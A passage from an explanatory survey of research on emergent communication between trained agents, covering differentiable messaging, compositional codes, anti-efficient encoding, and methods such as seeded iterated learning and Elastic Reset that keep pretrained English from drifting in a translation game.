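Foerster and colleagues got better results by connecting the agents' networks during training. In differentiable inter-agent learning, the speaker sends a real number instead of a 0 or a 1. The two networks then form one continuous calculation, so the training program can work out how a small change in the number would affect the listener's error and adjust the speaker's weights to reduce it. After training, the agents round their messages to 0 or 1. Random noise added during training pushes the numbers into two well-separated groups, so the rounding loses little. In the riddle with three prisoners, agents trained this way developed a code that a person can easily follow, using the switch to record whether one or two prisoners had visited before.

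A small example from the paper shows why this helps. The speaker sees one random bit, the listener sees another, and the reward is 1 or −1 depending on both bits and on the listener's action. Until the listener uses the message, the average reward is 0 for every action and every message, so a speaker that learns only from the reward gets no signal favoring one message over another. The gradient that comes back through the channel also depends on what the listener saw and did, so it does not average out to zero.

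In a harder test, two agents each saw a handwritten digit and had to name the other's digit after exchanging four usable bits, one per step. Agents that learned from reward alone failed. Agents trained with gradients passed through the communication channel developed a binary code for the ten digits.

The connection probably also makes the speaker and listener adapt more closely to each other. A score measures only how well a message worked, while the gradient gives the speaker a direction for changing the message to suit this particular listener.

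Words are harder to handle than single bits because a speaker has to choose among thousands of them. In *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, Havrylov and Titov (2017) trained a speaker to describe a photograph so that a listener could pick it out from 127 others. The speaker saw only the target and could use up to 14 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 meaningless ones.

The speaker draws each word in a lottery weighted by its probabilities. A tiny change in the probabilities usually leaves the same word as the winner, so the training program finds no slope to follow. The Gumbel-softmax trick gets around this in two steps. The program first adds a random number to the logarithm of each word's probability and picks the word with the highest total. If the random numbers come from a particular distribution, called the Gumbel distribution, each word wins exactly as often as its probability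 says it should. The program then replaces "pick the highest" with a blend of all the words, in which the winner has the most weight. The weight of word k is

wₖ = exp((ln pₖ + gₖ)/τ) / Σᵢ exp((ln pᵢ + gᵢ)/τ)

where p is a word's probability, g is its random number and τ, the temperature, controls how evenly the blend is spread.

For example, let "hat" have probability 0.6 and "book" 0.4, with random numbers of −0.19 and 1.03. Adding each random number to the natural log of the word's probability gives totals of −0.70 and 0.11, so "book" wins. At temperature 1 the blend is 69% "book" and 31% "hat", and at temperature 0.1 it is more than 99.9% "book". A slight rise in the probability of "hat" shifts the blend slightly, so the program can calculate how changes to the speaker's weights affect the blend.

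A blend can carry much more information than a word, and agents that trained on blends lost up to 20% of their success rate when they had to use real words. Havrylov and Titov therefore used a "straight-through" version, in which the listener receives the winning word and only the gradient calculation uses the blend. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (2022) describes the resulting gradient as biased and notes that it needs extra tuning. In checks after 400 updates, however, the gradient pointed in roughly the right direction more than 99% of the time. REINFORCE, the method used for the negotiation agents, usually needed about five times as many updates, although it did better when messages were one word long.

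The listener found the right photograph 95.65% of the time. In a small sample of messages, Havrylov and Titov found signs of a hierarchy. Messages that began with word 5747 were used for pictures of animals, and those that began with 5747 5747 7125 were used for a particular type of bear. They could not name a category that matched 5747 in third position.

Havrylov and Titov then added a KL penalty, with a language model of human captions as the reference. Success fell to 52.51%, the same as for a listener trained on the captions themselves, so the agents did better with their private code than with English-like text. The comparison is somewhat unfair to English, because people wrote the captions to describe a picture, not to distinguish it from 127 others. Havrylov and Titov also warn that the penalty does not preserve meanings, so "red" could end up standing for blue.

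In another run, the speaker learned to imitate captions for a quarter of the pictures throughout training, while playing the game with the rest. Its BLEU score was 19.5 with or without the game, so the game reward did no damage measurable by BLEU.

### The Task & Talk game

Several early papers reported that agents had invented languages people could interpret. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) tested how much that result depended on the limits researchers had set.

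The game has 64 objects, one for each combination of four colours, four shapes and four styles. A-bot sees an object that Q-bot cannot see. Q-bot's task, which A-bot does not know, is to report two of the object's attributes in a given order, such as colour and then shape. In each of two rounds, Q-bot sends one symbol and A-bot answers with one symbol. Q-bot then guesses the two values. Both agents score 1 if both values are right and −10 otherwise, and both learn by REINFORCE.

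The agents trained on 80% of the objects and were tested on the rest. They scored 100% on the training objects in every setting, so the differences between settings appeared in the test but not in the reward.

| Q-bot's symbols | A-bot's symbols | A-bot's memory | New objects, both values right | New objects, at least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Kept | 25.6% | 79.5% |
| 3 | 12 | Kept | 38.5% | 88.4% |
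| 3 | 4 | Erased each round | 74.4% | 94.9% |

Random guessing would get both values right about 6% of the time. The test had only about 78 questions, covering six tasks for each of about 13 objects (a fifth of the 64).

When each agent had 64 symbols, A-bot mostly ignored Q-bot's questions. It used its two answers together as a code for the whole object, and Q-bot looked up the values it needed from that code. Some objects had several codes. For example, both 14-31 and 40-1 stood for a filled red triangle. The agents had no shared code for objects missing from training, which explains the poor test score.

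The agents did not develop a human-like language with the second vocabulary, even though it had three question symbols for three attributes and twelve answer symbols for twelve values. Q-bot's first symbol indicated the pair of attributes it needed, and its second was redundant. A-bot then encoded the two values jointly across its two answers, so neither answer had a meaning on its own. The same symbol stood for different things in different tasks and rounds.

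Only the most restricted setting produced a compositional code, one in which the meaning of a message is built from the meanings of its parts. Q-bot sent X to ask for colour, Y for shape and Z for style. A-bot's symbol 1 always meant blue after X and triangle after Y. Kottur and colleagues explain that A-bot could not tell the rounds apart because it had no memory, so a symbol had to mean the same thing in both.

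The agents had little choice of code. Because A-bot has no memory, its answer can depend only on the object and the current question. Two answers with four symbols each give 16 combinations, and two attributes with four values each have 16 pairs of values, so a perfect code must use a different combination for each pair. Suppose Q-bot sends Y both when it needs shape and colour and when it needs shape and style. In the shape-and-colour task, the answer to Y cannot vary with style, because all 16 combinations are needed to distinguish the pairs of shape and colour. In the shape-and-style task, the same answer cannot vary with colour, so it can depend only on shape.

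The same reasoning applies to the other symbols. Each of the three pairs of attributes needs its own pair of questions, so every question symbol must be used in two tasks. If Q-bot always asks the same two questions for a given task, every perfect code is compositional.

Relaxing the limit on either memory or vocabulary would allow other codes again. If A-bot kept its memory but had only four symbols, Q-bot could name the task in its first question, and A-bot could use its two answers to encode the 16 pairs of values in any arrangement. If A-bot had no memory but had twelve symbols, two answers would give 144 combinations, leaving room for codes that mix attributes. Kottur and colleagues reduced the vocabulary and removed the memory in the same step, so their results do not separate the two effects.

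They also found that the restricted code became fixed one part at a time, with a jump in reward each time. Q-bot had settled on its opening question for most tasks by about the 20th round of training, and accuracy rose from 40% to 80% within about 25 rounds. For one remaining task, style and then colour, Q-bot did not settle on a question until about round 170, and the agents reached full accuracy soon afterwards.

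### How rare compositional codes are

A smaller example shows how many codes an unrestricted pair can choose from. It has 16 objects, one for each combination of four colours and four shapes, and 16 possible messages, made of two symbols with four possible values each. The table gives part of each of two codes invented for this example.

| Object | Compositional code | Arbitrary code |
|---|---|---|
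| Red square | 1-1 | 3-2 |
| Red circle | 1-2 | 1-4 |
| Blue square | 2-1 | 4-4 |
| Blue circle | 2-2 | 1-1 |

Any one-to-one code earns full reward, and there are 16! of them, or about 2.1 × 10¹³. In a compositional code with one position for each attribute, either colour or shape can come first. The four colours can be matched to the four symbols in 4! = 24 ways, and so can the four shapes. That makes 2 × 24 × 24 = 1,152 compositional codes, or about one in 18 billion of the one-to-one codes.

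A listener that has learned the compositional code from the other 15 objects can work out that 2-2 is a blue circle, even if it has never seen one, because it knows what 2 means in each position. In the arbitrary code, the parts of the other messages don't help it identify the new object. The compositional code is also easier for a person to learn, since it requires memorizing 8 symbol meanings instead of 16 unrelated messages.

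Training does not pick uniformly from the 16! codes, so compositional codes are more likely in practice than this fraction suggests. Some evidence comes from a common measure called topographic similarity, which is the rank correlation, over all pairs of objects, between how much the objects differ and how much their messages differ. An arbitrary code should score about 0, and the maximum is 1. In *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020) looked closely at one setting and found scores from 0.11 to 0.64 among the most successful codes. Similar objects tended to get similar messages, but the codes were far from fully regular.

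### Handling new objects without a compositional code

Chaabouni and colleagues tested whether agents that can describe new objects must have found a code with separate, readable parts. The objects had two to four attributes, with up to 100 values for each, and the listener had to reconstruct every attribute from the message. The researchers kept 10% of the combinations out of training, so the agents might train on blue triangles and red circles and then be tested on a blue circle.

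They introduced a stricter measure, positional disentanglement, which checks whether each position in a message is about one attribute:

posdis = (1/n) Σⱼ [I(sⱼ; a₁) − I(sⱼ; a₂)] / H(sⱼ)

Here n is the number of positions, sⱼ is the symbol in position j, and H measures how much that symbol varies. I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another, and a₁ and a₂ are the two attributes that the symbol reveals the most about. The compositional code in the table above scores 1 because the first symbol reveals everything about colour and nothing about shape. A position that reveals the same amount about a₁ and a₂ adds 0.

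With enough different objects, the agents described new ones almost perfectly, but agents with more compositional codes did not do reliably better. Test accuracy correlated significantly with any of the three measures of compositionality in only 4 of 141 settings. In the setting the team examined closely, codes with over 98% accuracy on new objects had positional scores anywhere from 0.02 to 0.72. High scores did seem to help, since 90% of the codes scoring above 0.5 reached good accuracy on new objects.

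Chaabouni and colleagues warn that agents may fail on new objects simply because a game has too few possible combinations of attributes, and they cite Kottur and colleagues' Task & Talk study as an example. In Task & Talk, each colour can appear with only 16 combinations of shape and style. More variety helped even when the number of different training examples stayed the same, because each value then appeared alongside many others. The small vocabulary that forced a compositional code in Task & Talk may not be a practical remedy in larger games. In settings with at least 625 objects, agents needed on average about six times as many possible messages as objects before they could learn at all, so a vocabulary that tight would have stopped them from learning.

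Researchers still disagree about the benefits of compositional codes. Chaabouni and colleagues found that new agents learn them more easily. *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality* (2020) reports toy experiments with hand-written codes in which networks learned some non-compositional codes as fast as compositional ones, or faster. According to *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024), Conklin and Smith re-analysed Chaabouni's setting in 2022 and traced the missing correlation between compositionality and generalization to a flaw in topographic similarity. The same review cites evidence that networks, like people, generalize better from more structured languages.

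The flaw in the measure weakens the claim that structure and generalization are unrelated, but it does not make the codes easier to read. *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages* (2022) acknowledges reports of agents that handled unseen data well with codes that scored low on other measures. Success on new objects is therefore poor evidence that an outsider could understand the messages.

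### Long messages for common items

In every human language studied, frequent words tend to be shorter than rare ones. In the popular account of the 2017 negotiation agents, machines drop English for something more efficient. If so, the codes that agents invent should show the same pattern even more strongly.

*Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2019) found the reverse. The speaker had to identify one of 1,000 items, and the most common item came up 1,000 times as often as the rarest. In the setting closest to human language, the speaker had 39 symbols plus an end mark and could send messages of up to 30 symbols. Two symbols and an end mark would have been enough to identify any item, since 39 × 39 is 1,521. The average lengths below give common items more weight.

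| Code | Average message length |
|---|---|
| Shortest possible code | 2.29 |
| English words, in letters | 3.68 |
| Agents with a penalty on length | 7.22 |
| Agents without a penalty | 29.40 |

The agents used messages of nearly the maximum length for every item, and the most frequent items got the longest messages. The reward did not depend on message length, so the speaker received no penalty for long messages.

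To find the cause, the team examined untrained networks. Untrained speakers were not biased toward long messages, but untrained listeners produced more distinct internal responses to the trained speakers' long messages than to English words or other short codes. The speaker had apparently adapted to a bias that the listener had from the start. This is direct evidence that training is more likely to produce some successful codes than others, and that the likelier codes are not necessarily suited to people.

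The length penalty made messages for frequent items shorter, much as frequent words are shorter in human languages, but it slowed learning, and a strong enough penalty prevented learning altogether. The agents also repeated the same symbol far more often than expected by chance, and the team did not establish why. Repetition like Bob and Alice's can therefore appear in agents that have never seen English. Chaabouni and colleagues used only one type of small recurrent network, and other architectures may have different biases.

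### Symbols that do not stand for things

Even a short, regular code can mislead human readers about what its symbols refer to. In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) rebuilt a game by Lazaridou and colleagues in which a speaker and a listener see the same two photographs of different things, such as a beaver and a bayonet. The speaker sends one symbol to identify the target. In a harder version, the listener sees different photographs of the same two things, which should encourage the agents to use symbols for general concepts.

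Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the image data with random numbers. Agents trained on identical photographs still identified the target 95% of the time, and those trained on different photographs 87% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The noise contained no objects, so the agents must have compared the two inputs in some other way. When the experimenters made the other noise input the target, the speaker's preferred symbol changed in over 99% of cases. A symbol seems to have meant something like "the one with more of this property", where the property is a low-level pattern that has no name in English.

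A second measurement makes it more likely that the agents ignored concepts when they looked at real photographs, which their success on noise does not prove by itself. Bouchacourt and Baroni compared which pictures each network treated as similar. In the game with identical photographs, the speaker's and the listener's similarities correlated at 0.98 after successful training, but each correlated at only 0.33 with those in the original image data. Two photographs of avocados, similar in that data, had become dissimilar to both agents, while a cabin in a field and a telephone had become nearly identical.

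In pairs that failed to learn the game, the speaker's representations of the images stayed closer to the original image data, with a similarity score of 0.58. Learning to communicate had made the agents' representations less like that data. A person who saw that a certain symbol often accompanied animals could easily conclude, wrongly, that it meant "animal".

### Agents that move, act and talk

In most of these games, one agent only speaks and the other only listens. In *From Grunts to Grammar* (Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues, 2025), both agents move around a five-by-five grid, send messages and act on the messages they receive. The grid contains two items, and each agent can see the score of only one of them. To succeed, both agents have to pick up the higher-scoring item at the same moment. At each step, an agent can send one of four symbols. The agents share no weights and pass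 no gradients to each other, so they learn only from reward.

After training, the experimenters paired agents with their partners and with exact copies of themselves:

| Training | Success with other agents | Success with a copy of itself | Similarity of messages between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, always paired with each other | 98.7% | 6.5% | 0.22 |
| Two agents, also paired with copies of themselves | 96.8% | 96.8% | 0.60 |
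| Three agents, paired with each other | 97.7% | 94.4% | 0.53 |

Two agents trained only with each other developed a near-perfect protocol, but neither could communicate with a copy of itself. Apparently each agent had learned to send one code and understand another. The reward did not require the two codes to match, and the mismatch could not have been detected if one agent had always spoken and the other had always listened. Adding a third agent removed most of the mismatch. An agent with two partners has to understand both, which is easier if they send similar messages.

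The benefit of more partners depends on which agents train together. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues arranged 15 agents in a ring and let each train only with its two neighbours. When the agents also practised with copies of themselves, success fell gradually with the distance between agents, much as dialects become harder to understand farther from home. Without that practice, an agent's messages could resemble a distant agent's more than its own partner's. Earlier work had found that larger groups produced less similar messages. The team suggests that its results may differ because the earlier work used one-way messages and centralized training.

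More partners made the agents' codes more consistent with one another, but no closer to any human language. A simple statistical classifier trained on 3,500 recorded message sequences predicted the items' scores and positions better than chance, so the messages carried information about what the agents had seen. In games where both items had high scores and an agent could not guess from its own item alone, agents succeeded 85% of the time with messages and 40% without them. When they could not send messages but could see each other move, they succeeded 60% of the time, which suggests that their movements conveyed some of the information.

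## Experiments with translation agents that start in English

Researchers studying how a pretrained language erodes need agents that start in English and a way to score that English as it changes. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) provided both through a game based on machine translation. Later researchers used the same game to compare ways of preventing drift.

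### From French to German through English

The speaker reads a French sentence and writes an English message. The listener reads only that message and writes a German sentence. The reward depends only on the German sentence.

Lee and colleagues first pretrained the agents separately on translated TED talks. The speaker learned to translate French into English, and the listener learned to translate English into German. The researchers then trained the two together on Multi30k, a set of 30,000 photographs, each captioned in all three languages. They used the French and German captions for training and kept the English ones for scoring.

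During joint training the speaker learned by REINFORCE, the policy gradient method from the negotiation study, with the reward

R = log p_B(German caption | English message)

where p_B is the probability that the listener gives to the human-written German caption. If a caption has ten words and the listener gives each correct word a probability of 0.5, the reward is 10 × ln 0.5, or about −6.9. At 0.6 per word it rises to −5.1. The listener learned at the same time to produce the right German from whatever the speaker had written. It could learn to translate a misused word as readily as a correct one, so the pair was free to co-adapt.

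In translation, unlike negotiation, every message has a reference. The French sentence determines what the speaker has to express, and the English caption shows how a person expressed it. The BLEU score of the English therefore tracks drift throughout training, and the BLEU score of the German tracks success at the task. Good paraphrases also lower a BLEU score, so the change from the starting score is more informative than the score itself.

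The messages also grew very long. Nothing rewarded the speaker for ending a sentence, and it tended to repeat the same word. Extra words lower BLEU even if the rest of the message is good English, so Lee and colleagues capped each message at the length of the French sentence. Their scores probably understate how far the agents would have drifted without the cap.

### What the task reward did to the English

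Lee and colleagues ran each jointly trained version three times and averaged the scores. The language model in this table learned from Wikipedia text.

| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained agents, no joint training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Speaker fixed, listener trained | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both trained, task reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Task reward and image reward | 14.20 | 26.23 |
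| Task reward and language-model reward | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Task reward and both extra rewards | 23.65 | 27.87 |

With the task reward alone, the German score rose by 8 points and the English score fell by 15. Most of the German gain did not require drift. Training only the listener raised the German score from 16.30 to 22.37, probably because the agents had been pretrained on talks and had to adapt to captions. Training the speaker as well raised the German score by another 2.1 points and lowered the English score by 14.8.

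The messages drifted in both grammar and meaning. For a picture of an old man in a black jacket, one speaker wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then kept repeating "table", but the listener still produced the German word for "man". In another run, the speaker used "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 test captions that mentioned a child. No training text linked the two words, so the agents must have learned the new meaning while playing the game.

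The speaker trained on task reward alone lost many grammatical words. When a human translation of a TED sentence contained the "to" of an infinitive, the speaker produced it 22% of the time, compared with 38% for nouns. Lee and colleagues suggest that the listener needs the content words to write German but can do without much of the grammar. Verbs fit this explanation poorly, since the speaker recovered only 17% of them.

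Much of each message in the drifted English was repetition, so it was not a compact code. After joint training, the speaker used more different words across all the captions (3,197, up from 2,867) but fewer in each sentence (9.2, down from 12.0).

### Rewards for plausible English and for matching a picture

The first remedy adds the opinion of a language model to the speaker's reward:

R = log p_B(German caption | English message) + β_LM × log p_LM(English message)

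Here p_LM is the probability that a fixed language model gives to the message, and β_LM sets how much that probability counts toward the reward. A message that keeps repeating the word "table" is improbable English, so it earns less reward. Adding this term raised the English score from 12.38 to 21.63.

The language model never sees the French sentence, so it cannot be used to check whether a plausible message is the right one. The speaker also picked up the language model's biases. It began adding quotation marks to its messages, which are common in language models' training text but rare in captions. The speaker also used fewer adjectives. In the old man's case, it wrote a nearly correct sentence about a man in a jacket but left out that the jacket was black.

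The second remedy is grounding, which ties a message to something outside the text. Each caption in Multi30k belongs to a photograph, and a separate network, pretrained on pictures with human captions, can rate how well a message fits the photograph:

R = log p_B(German caption | English message) + β_G × log p_G(image | English message)

The speaker and listener never see the pictures. In the combined version, the speaker receives both extra terms.

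The two terms can favour different words, as an invented example shows. Suppose a photograph shows a child on a rock, and the listener has come to translate both "man" and "child" as the German for "child", so both words earn the same task reward. Captions mention men more often, so the language model gives log-probabilities of −11 to "a man sits on a rock" and −12 to "a child sits on a rock". The image network gives the same sentences −3 and −0.5. With both weights at 0.1, the language model term is 0.1 higher for "man", and the image term is 0.25 higher for "child". Training with only the language model term would therefore push the speaker towards "man", but adding the image term pushes it towards "child".

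The real agents behaved roughly this way. With the image reward added to the language-model reward, the speaker recovered 26% of verbs, up from 18%, and 33% of adjectives, up from 21%. Lee and colleagues found no case like "punk" in the version with both rewards. The image reward without the language-model reward did little for the English score, which reached only 14.20.

The evidence that grounding helps is weaker than the evidence that the language model helps. With a Wikipedia language model, adding pictures raised the English score by 2.0 points, but the scores of the version with pictures had a standard deviation of 1.9 between runs. Lee and colleagues report that the difference is statistically significant, but they compared sentences from one run of each version, so their test does not account for variation between runs.

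Better-matched text helped more than pictures did. A language model trained on captions from MS COCO, another picture collection, brought the English score to 25.05 without an image reward, and adding that reward raised it by 1.2 points. How much pictures can help also depends on the subject matter. A photograph can show whether "child" is the right word, but few sentences in a negotiation or a plan have a matching photograph.

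### Why the constrained agents translated better

In this experiment, every version trained with the extra rewards beat the unconstrained one in German, by up to 3.6 points, even though the rewards rule out codes that the agents could otherwise use. So the unconstrained agents could have done better at the task by staying closer to English.

The size of the search is probably part of the reason. A vocabulary of about 20,000 words allows some 4 × 10⁵¹ twelve-word messages, almost all of them useless, and REINFORCE gives the speaker one noisy score for each message it tries. Lee and colleagues argue that the constraints restrict the speaker to a smaller and more stable set. The listener has also learned English in pretraining, so each time the speaker abandons an English usage, the listener has to learn a replacement from the captions alone.

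The extra rewards also bring in outside knowledge. The image network was trained on thousands of captioned pictures, and its score gives the speaker additional feedback on whether a message has the right content. Grounding alone raised the German score by 1.7 points even though the messages remained far from English, which suggests that some of the benefit comes from this added information rather than from keeping the language intact.

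If noisy training is the main reason for the advantage, a better training method should shrink it. Later experiments with the same game are relevant to this prediction.

### Seeded iterated learning

A language model, an image network and captioned pictures are a lot to ask for. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, proposed a method that needs none of them and uses no human text after pretraining. It works with two pairs of agents, which they call students and teachers:

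1. Copy the student speaker and the student listener. The copies are the teachers.
2. Train the teachers together on the task for a fixed number of steps. They improve at the task and begin to drift.
3. Have the teacher speaker write messages for many situations, always choosing its most probable words, and train the student speaker to imitate them for a short time.
4. Freeze the student speaker and train the student listener on the task, so that it adjusts to the student's messages.
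5. Return to step 1 with the updated students.

In the translation game, one round had 4,000 steps of task training, 200 of imitation and 300 for the listener.

Seeded iterated learning is based on research into how human languages change as each generation learns from the one before. A learner who hears only a few examples picks up the regular patterns and misses many of the exceptions, so the language becomes more regular over generations. In seeded iterated learning, the student imitates the teacher only briefly, which limits its examples in a similar way. It should therefore learn the teacher's consistent improvements but not its erratic behavior.

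This filter favours regular language, which is not necessarily English. If a teacher always wrote "punk" for "child", the student could learn that as easily as a correct usage, so the researcher has to stop the teacher before a new habit becomes consistent. The student's existing English also helps, which is why the method is called "seeded". Mathematical work that Lu and colleagues cite shows that iterated learning among ideal learners ends in a language that depends on the learners' biases, whatever language they began with. Starting each student from random weights would therefore lose the English. When each student started from the original pretrained model instead, the English survived but the task score soon stopped rising, so each new student starts from the previous one.

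### A test with 25 words

Lu and colleagues first tried the method on a version of David Lewis's signalling game. Each object has five properties, with five possible values per property, so there are 3,125 possible objects. The vocabulary has 25 words, one for each value, and a correct message names the five values in order. Because the researchers defined the language, they could check every word.

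The agents were pretrained on only 10 objects and then played the game with 30 more, because with more pretraining they solved the whole game in the given language and there was no drift to study. On new objects after pretraining, about 65% of the words were correct and the listener recovered about 65% of the properties.

All methods reached a perfect task score on the 30 training objects. On new objects, agents trained on the task alone scored higher on the task than on the language, so the listener was recovering some properties from wrong words. For one property value, a neighbouring word slowly displaced the correct one. Seeded iterated learning scored best on both measures.

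However, even the agents trained on the task alone ended with better language than they started with. They had learned only part of the vocabulary before the game, and they picked up some of the rest by playing it. The toy game therefore tests how well agents finish learning a language as much as how well they retain it.

A moderate length of training for the teachers worked best. If it was too short, imitation kept interrupting their progress, and if it was too long, the students copied teachers that had already drifted. Very long imitation lowered the scores only when the students imitated the teacher's full set of probabilities instead of its top choices. The researchers had expected a drop with top choices too, because long imitation should let the students memorize the teachers' drifted language. Choosing only the most probable words appears to filter out some of the drift by itself.

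### The trade-off in the translation game

For the translation game, Lu and colleagues replaced REINFORCE with the straight-through version of the Gumbel-softmax trick, which passes the listener's error back to the speaker. They compared their method with supervised self-play, a descendant of the interleaved imitation steps from 2017. Supervised self-play minimizes

task loss + α × loss on the pretraining text

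at every step, so a larger α holds the agents closer to human sentences. The table gives averages over five runs, each taken at the point where German was best. The last column shows how often a separate image network could pick the right photograph out of 20 from the English message.

| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU | Right photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained agents | 29.39 | 15.68 | 21.9% |
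| Speaker fixed | 29.39 | 22.02 | 21.9% |
| Task only | 14.5 | 27.11 | 9.7% |
| Task only, with a length cap | 23.41 | 26.94 | 18.9% |
| Supervised self-play, α = 0.1 | 19.16 | 27.43 | 13.6% |
| Supervised self-play, α = 1 | 29.73 | 27.35 | 23.7% |
| Supervised self-play, α = 5 | 30.84 | 24.64 | 23.5% |
| Seeded iterated learning | 29.4 | 28.29 | 21.7% |

Seeded iterated learning raised the German score by 12.6 points and left the English score unchanged. In the main text, Lu and colleagues report that training on the task alone raised German by 11.3 points and lowered English by 10.2. The table, which comes from their appendix, gives an English loss of 14.9. The agents drifted badly by either figure, but the 10.2 may be an error, since it matches the row for supervised self-play at α = 0.1.

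Supervised self-play involves a trade-off between translation quality and preserving English, which depends on α. With α at 0.1, the agents translate well but lose a third of their English score. At 5, they keep their English but score nearly 4 points lower in German than with seeded iterated learning. At α = 1, however, supervised self-play comes within a point of seeded iterated learning in German and slightly beats it on both measures of English.

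The last column is useful because the image network took no part in the training. It did only about twice as well as guessing on English messages from agents trained on the task alone. Lu and colleagues also checked the messages with a language model and found that seeded iterated learning made the English more probable than before. The image network's accuracy did not improve, however, so the messages became more typical without becoming more informative.

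The unconstrained agents trailed the best method by only 1.2 points in German, and they trailed supervised self-play at α = 1 by 0.2. In the earlier experiment by Lee and colleagues, which used REINFORCE, the gap was as large as 3.6. The two studies differ in other ways, but we would expect a smaller gap here if noisy training had hurt the earlier agents' performance.

A KL penalty did badly in the same setting. The appendix splits it into two parts:

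−KL(p‖q) = H(p) + Σ p(m) log q(m)

The first part of the penalty, H(p), is the entropy of the speaker's choices, which is larger when the speaker spreads its probability over more messages. The second part is the language-model reward that Lee and colleagues used. With the full penalty at a weight of 0.1, the agents did worse in both languages than agents with no protection against drift. Without the entropy part, they did better in both languages than unprotected agents, but still drifted more than under seeded iterated learning. The choice of q probably matters here, because Lu and colleagues used a model of English captions that never sees the French, and a speaker that matched it perfectly would write captions at random.

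### Drift returns when the protection stops

In another test, Lu and colleagues ran seeded iterated learning for 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and then switched to ordinary task training. Each time, the English score immediately began to fall sharply while the task score kept rising. The method had been undoing drift throughout, without bringing the agents to a point where their English was stable.

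In the two-message game of Jacob and colleagues, agents that both start with mostly correct English never drift, so the game does not predict this. The reasons may include words that the speaker barely knows, as with the negotiation agents, and grammar that does not affect the German score.

Lu and colleagues also compared each student with the teacher it had just imitated. In most rounds, the language model assigned a higher probability to the student's English than to the teacher's, even though the student had learned only from the teacher's messages. This directly supports the idea that brief imitation removes irregularities.

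### A late collapse and a combined method

Later the same year, the team trained the agents for longer in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020). With supervised self-play, the agents' English stayed steady for about 150,000 steps and then suddenly collapsed. The collapse happened again when the team repeated the run. A larger α delayed it but lowered the German score. Results taken at the best point of a run, like those in the table above, can hide this kind of failure.

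The team looked for the cause of the drift in the gradients, the directions in which each loss would move the speaker's weights. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. For most of the training, the cosine between the gradients of the task loss and the human-text loss stayed near 0. It turned negative at about the time the English collapsed. The researchers suspect that the two losses eventually required incompatible changes because the human text came from talks while the task used captions. They say they have not shown how such a conflict would trigger the drift.

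Seeded iterated learning had a different weakness. Its speaker wrote messages that looked like English, but it had become worse at predicting what people write. Given real French captions, it assigned much lower probability to the human translations than the speaker from supervised self-play did. This narrowing of the speaker's English does not show up when a language model scores only the speaker's own messages.

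The combined method, supervised seeded iterated learning, changes only the teachers' training, which now uses the task loss plus α times the human-text loss. The students imitate the teachers as before, so they never have to follow two conflicting losses at once. Over 200,000 steps and five runs, the combined method matched the others in German, finished with the highest English score and did not collapse. It also predicted human translations better than seeded iterated learning, though not as well as supervised self-play. Lu and colleagues show these results as curves without a table of scores, so the size of the advantage is hard to state.

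When the team instead mixed the human sentences into the messages that the students imitated, training became unstable and the outcome depended heavily on the proportions. Even the best mixture did worse than the combined method. The combined method is slower, taking 24 hours per run compared with 18 for seeded iterated learning and 17 for training on the task alone.

### Elastic Reset

Noukhovitch and co-authors (2023) used a more direct method called Elastic Reset. It keeps a running average of the agent's weights during training. At regular intervals, it resets the agent's weights to that average, then resets the average to the original pretrained weights. Lu and colleagues had found that starting every student from the pretrained model halted progress on the task. Elastic Reset avoids this because the average lies between the pretrained model and the current one, so the agent keeps part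 of what it has learned.

To illustrate the effect, suppose a single weight starts at 0, training raises it by 1 at every step, and each new average is 99% of the old average plus 1% of the current weight. After 100 steps, the weight is 100 and the average is about 37. The reset moves the weight to 37 and the average to 0. After another 100 steps, the weight is 137 and the average is about 61, so the next reset moves the weight to 61. The weight after each reset keeps rising, but it never passes about 102. Without resets, the weight would keep rising for as long as training lasted. Real training does not push weights so steadily, but the example shows how resets can limit the distance from the pretrained model without any penalty in the reward.

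Noukhovitch and co-authors report that the method reaches a higher reward with less drift in the same number of training steps, and that its results on the translation game are state of the art.

The same paper also applies Elastic Reset to a film-review task and to a question-answering chatbot built on the seven-billion-parameter language model LLaMA-7B. In those tests, a single model learns from a reward, without a listener that adapts alongside it. The paper appears to be the last to use the translation game. Nobody seems to have published results from the game since 2024, so there are none for current models. The 2019 and 2020 experiments used single-layer recurrent networks with 256 units, which are tiny by today's standards.

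### How readable the preserved English was

An English score that stays at 29 means the messages are about as good as the pretrained speaker's, which were often poor. For the caption "a man in a harness climbing a rock wall", the pretrained speaker of Lu and colleagues produced "a man named after a rock man". After seeded iterated learning, the message was "a man that the datawall of the datad". The average score held steady, but the speaker still produced non-words built from fragments for rare words.

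Lu and colleagues also asked 22 people to choose the better of two English sentences, sometimes showing them the French original. When they could see the French, people preferred seeded iterated learning to task-only training in 88% of comparisons, and supervised self-play to task-only training in 84%. They strongly preferred human captions to the output of every method. They preferred seeded iterated learning to supervised self-play 63% of the time, but with so few comparisons this could be chance (p = 0.15). The ratings confirm that people notice the drift in unprotected agents, but they do not show which remedy is best.

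The game is also a narrow use of language. The speaker sends one message of about a dozen words describing something visible, and the listener cannot ask what it meant. In a conversation, a confused listener could push the speaker back to plainer wording, or the two could develop new habits over several turns. The speaker also cannot choose between different true statements, because the French sentence determines what it has to say. A good English score in this game is therefore no evidence that agents are free of pragmatic drift. The people in the rating study compared sentences and did not have to act on a message, as the trained listener did.

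## Experiments with human listeners

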